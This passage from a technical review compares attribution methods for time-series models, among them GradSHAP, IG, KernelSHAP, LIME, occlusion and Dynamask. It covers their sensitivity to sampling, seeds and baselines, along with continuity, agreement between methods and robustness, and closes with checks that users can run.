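The number of draws could explain part of it. Pandey and colleagues used 20. Mercier and colleagues report only that they kept the default settings, without naming their software. Their method names match those in Captum, where the default is five draws. On model A, making five new draws for each explanation would produce an average maximum sensitivity of about 1.25 over 10 copies, even if the copies were identical to the input. Twenty draws would produce about 0.6. GradSHAP's measured values, from 0.66 to 1.04, lie between these.

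The seeds probably matter more. Pandey and colleagues reset the random seed before every GradSHAP call, so the explanations of the intact and the damaged history probably used the same points on the path, which would have cancelled much of the sampling error. Mercier and colleagues also fixed their seeds, but if they did so once at the start of each experiment and used Captum's sensitivity function, which does not reset the seed, every call drew new points. With shared points, raising both readings in model A by 0.02 would change the gradient for only about 1% of draws.

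Patel's income data also show directly that keeping the seed fixed makes LIME look more stable than it is. When LIME used the same seed before and after a real change to the age variable, the rankings had a median correlation of at least 0.986. When only the seed changed, the correlation was 0.944.

The two studies also used different measures. Multiplying all the scores by the same factor doesn't affect a correlation, but maximum sensitivity includes the full change. On model B, GradSHAP's two scores are 24α² and 12α² for a draw at α, so their sizes vary widely from run to run but the first is always twice the second. On real data, too, the sizes of GradSHAP's scores may have varied more than their rankings. In the test that restores cells in order of importance, GradSHAP needed almost as few cells as IG on all six datasets, which would be surprising if its rankings were as unstable as its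 sensitivity suggests.

Few draws, new seeds and a measure that is sensitive to scale are therefore enough to explain the disagreement, but this is an inference from the settings, since neither study repeated its test with the other's choices. The ranking by Pandey and colleagues also warrants caution. DeepLIFT was among their least stable methods and DeepSHAP among their most stable, although DeepSHAP's baselines were so close to zero that the two should have produced nearly identical scores.

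Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond single-model XAI*, a study of tabular data, that the method used to create the altered copies can also strongly influence the result. They move each record slightly towards a similar real record and discard any copy whose predicted class changes. By contrast, adding independent noise at every time step turns a smooth heart-rate curve into a jagged one. Near a decision threshold, it can also change the prediction, in which case the explanation should change too.

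### Another baseline

Kokhlikyan and colleagues list IG, DeepLIFT, the SHAP variants, feature ablation, LIME and occlusion as methods whose results depend on the baseline. Changing the baseline can alter an explanation as much as sampling error does in the noisiest methods. In the earlier risk score that adds heart rate and lactate, switching the baseline from zero to the average patient changes the explanation by 83% of its original size, close to KernelSHAP's sensitivity of 0.888 on FordA. Both explanations are exact, so repeated runs would not reduce the difference between them.

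Captum recommends giving GradSHAP more than one baseline. The result then depends less on any single baseline, but it has a second source of sampling error, because each draw also picks a baseline at random. For model B with 20 draws, the standard error of the first reading's score is 20% of the score with the baseline (0, 0), and 36% with two equally likely baselines, (0, 0) and (2, 0). Running IG once for each baseline avoids this extra error and also shows whether the scores differ between baselines, which can't be seen from GradSHAP's average.

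### Jumps between adjacent time steps

The continuity score is the average absolute difference between a variable's attributions at consecutive time steps. Lower values mean a smoother heatmap. On FordA, Mercier and colleagues measured 0.054 for occlusion, 0.081 for GradSHAP, 0.082 for feature ablation, 0.086 for IG, 0.088 for LIME and 0.197 for KernelSHAP.

They attribute the rougher maps of gradient methods to noisy gradients and recommend perturbation methods when people will inspect the results. But feature ablation, a perturbation method, was about as rough as IG on FordA and rougher on two of the other datasets. Occlusion's advantage probably comes from its overlapping windows, since averaging over them smooths any set of scores.

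A smoother heatmap can also be less accurate. Suppose a single faulty reading in a series of 50 steps determines the prediction, and a correct heatmap gives that reading an attribution of 1 and every other reading 0. The heatmap's continuity score is 2/49, or 0.041, where lower is smoother. Spreading the same total evenly over five steps improves the score fivefold, to 0.008, but assigns 80% of the attribution to the wrong steps. The score also depends on scale, because halving every attribution halves it. On the FaceDetection data, LIME had the smoothest maps, with a continuity score of 0.001, but also the highest sensitivity, at 1.561. A map that is almost empty except for a few scattered attributions could produce both figures.

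### Agreement between methods, and with a broken model

Mercier and colleagues compared the methods' heatmaps by the correlation of their scores, the correlation of their ranks, and the Jaccard similarity of their lists of the most important 10% of cells. Jaccard similarity is the number of cells on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For FordA each list has 50 cells, so two lists that share 25 have a similarity of 25/75, or 0.33. Two random lists would share about five, for a similarity of about 0.05.

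Most methods agreed fairly well. KernelSHAP and Dynamask, the method that learns a mask, differed from all the others, and LIME was also somewhat less similar. Sampling error is again the likely reason for KernelSHAP, since it estimates the same values as permutation sampling and should have agreed closely with it. Noise also limits how closely a method's results can match those of any other method. If two runs of a method have a correlation of 0.25 and their errors are independent, its correlation with any other method should not exceed 0.5, the square root of 0.25. It therefore makes sense to compare repeated runs of a method before comparing it with other methods.

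Agreement between methods is weak evidence of accuracy, because IG and DeepLIFT can produce matching but misleading heatmaps when they use the same poor baseline.

In the weight-randomisation test on the CharacterTrajectories data, randomising a single layer made most methods' heatmaps unrecognisable. When Mercier and colleagues randomised the upper layers, rank correlations with the original heatmaps fell by 0.5 or more for every method except guided backpropagation.

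Mercier and colleagues also trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its heatmaps with those of the normal network. The correlations were low for all methods, between 0.05 and 0.2. They were about three times as high for IG, GradSHAP, gradient × input and guided backpropagation as for KernelSHAP, Dynamask and plain gradients. Mercier and colleagues count the lower correlations in favour of the last three methods.

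KernelSHAP may not deserve that credit. If a method's repeat runs barely agree on one network, its explanations will also correlate weakly between two networks, whether or not it responds to what they learned. The test should therefore compare the correlation between networks with the correlation between repeat runs on the unchanged network. IG, GradSHAP and gradient × input multiply gradients by the input, which is the same for both networks, so some similarity between their explanations is unavoidable.

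### Stable and wrong

A heatmap that gives every cell the same score, whatever the input, is useless, yet its maximum sensitivity and continuity score are both 0. Occlusion comes close to this on model A, where it gives both readings 0 on every run. In practice, Dynamask had a sensitivity of 0.0000 on all six of Mercier and colleagues' datasets because it pushes every score towards 0 or 1, and slight noise does not flip them. But on CharacterTrajectories, recovering 90% of the predictions required restoring 55% of the cells with Dynamask, compared with 12% with IG.

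Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo (2024), in *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods*, use "robustness" in another sense, closer to accuracy: whether a method finds the important readings in nearly every series or only on average. In one of their examples, corrupting the 15% of readings that DeepSHAP ranked highest lowered the model's score by an average of 0.66. The drop was large for some series and close to zero for others, where the selected readings were scattered over the whole series. A clinician looking at one patient would want to know how often the drop is close to zero.

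One study tested six methods on 20 public datasets with an LSTM, a Transformer and a convolutional network. KernelSHAP had the lowest average performance on every dataset and network. Permutation sampling was the most consistent method on the LSTM and the Transformer, and DeepSHAP was the most consistent on the convolutional network. On the LSTM and the Transformer, IG, DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and GradSHAP did well on some datasets and failed on others.

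Wei and colleagues' two measures are harder to defend than the idea behind them. Skewness shows whether a few series lie far to one side, and kurtosis shows how heavy the tails of the distribution are. Neither measures how widely the drops are spread, so drops spread evenly between 0 and 1 have the same skewness and kurtosis as drops spread evenly between 0.80 and 0.81. In one test, KernelSHAP got a high kurtosis score because its drops clustered near zero, which means it failed consistently. Wei and colleagues point this out and advise checking the average first. The share of series with a drop below some fixed level, such as 0.2, would answer the clinician's question more directly.

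### Checks that a user can run

- **Repeat runs.** Run any method that samples about ten times with different seeds, and compare both the rankings and the sizes of the scores. Patel found that changing how the data recorded age could move KernelSHAP's score for it by up to 59 times the run-to-run variation while the ranking of features hardly changed, so a rank correlation alone can miss a large shift.
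- **Error bars.** Report each score with its standard deviation across runs. The SHAP library's version of GradSHAP can also return variances. To decide whether lactate really outranks heart rate, compute the difference within each run and see how often it changes sign. The errors of two cells can be linked, as they are in model A.
- **More samples.** If ten runs still disagree about the top readings, increase the number of samples or group the cells into segments.
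- **Several baselines.** Show a heatmap for each one, such as the average patient and yesterday's record, and state which comparison each heatmap makes.
- **Realistic noise.** Disturb the input by about as much as the sensor's own measurement error, with a new seed each time, and compare the change with that between repeat runs on the undisturbed series.

Fixing and recording the random seed lets someone else reproduce a heatmap exactly. This does not make the heatmap more reliable, because every run repeats the same sampling error.
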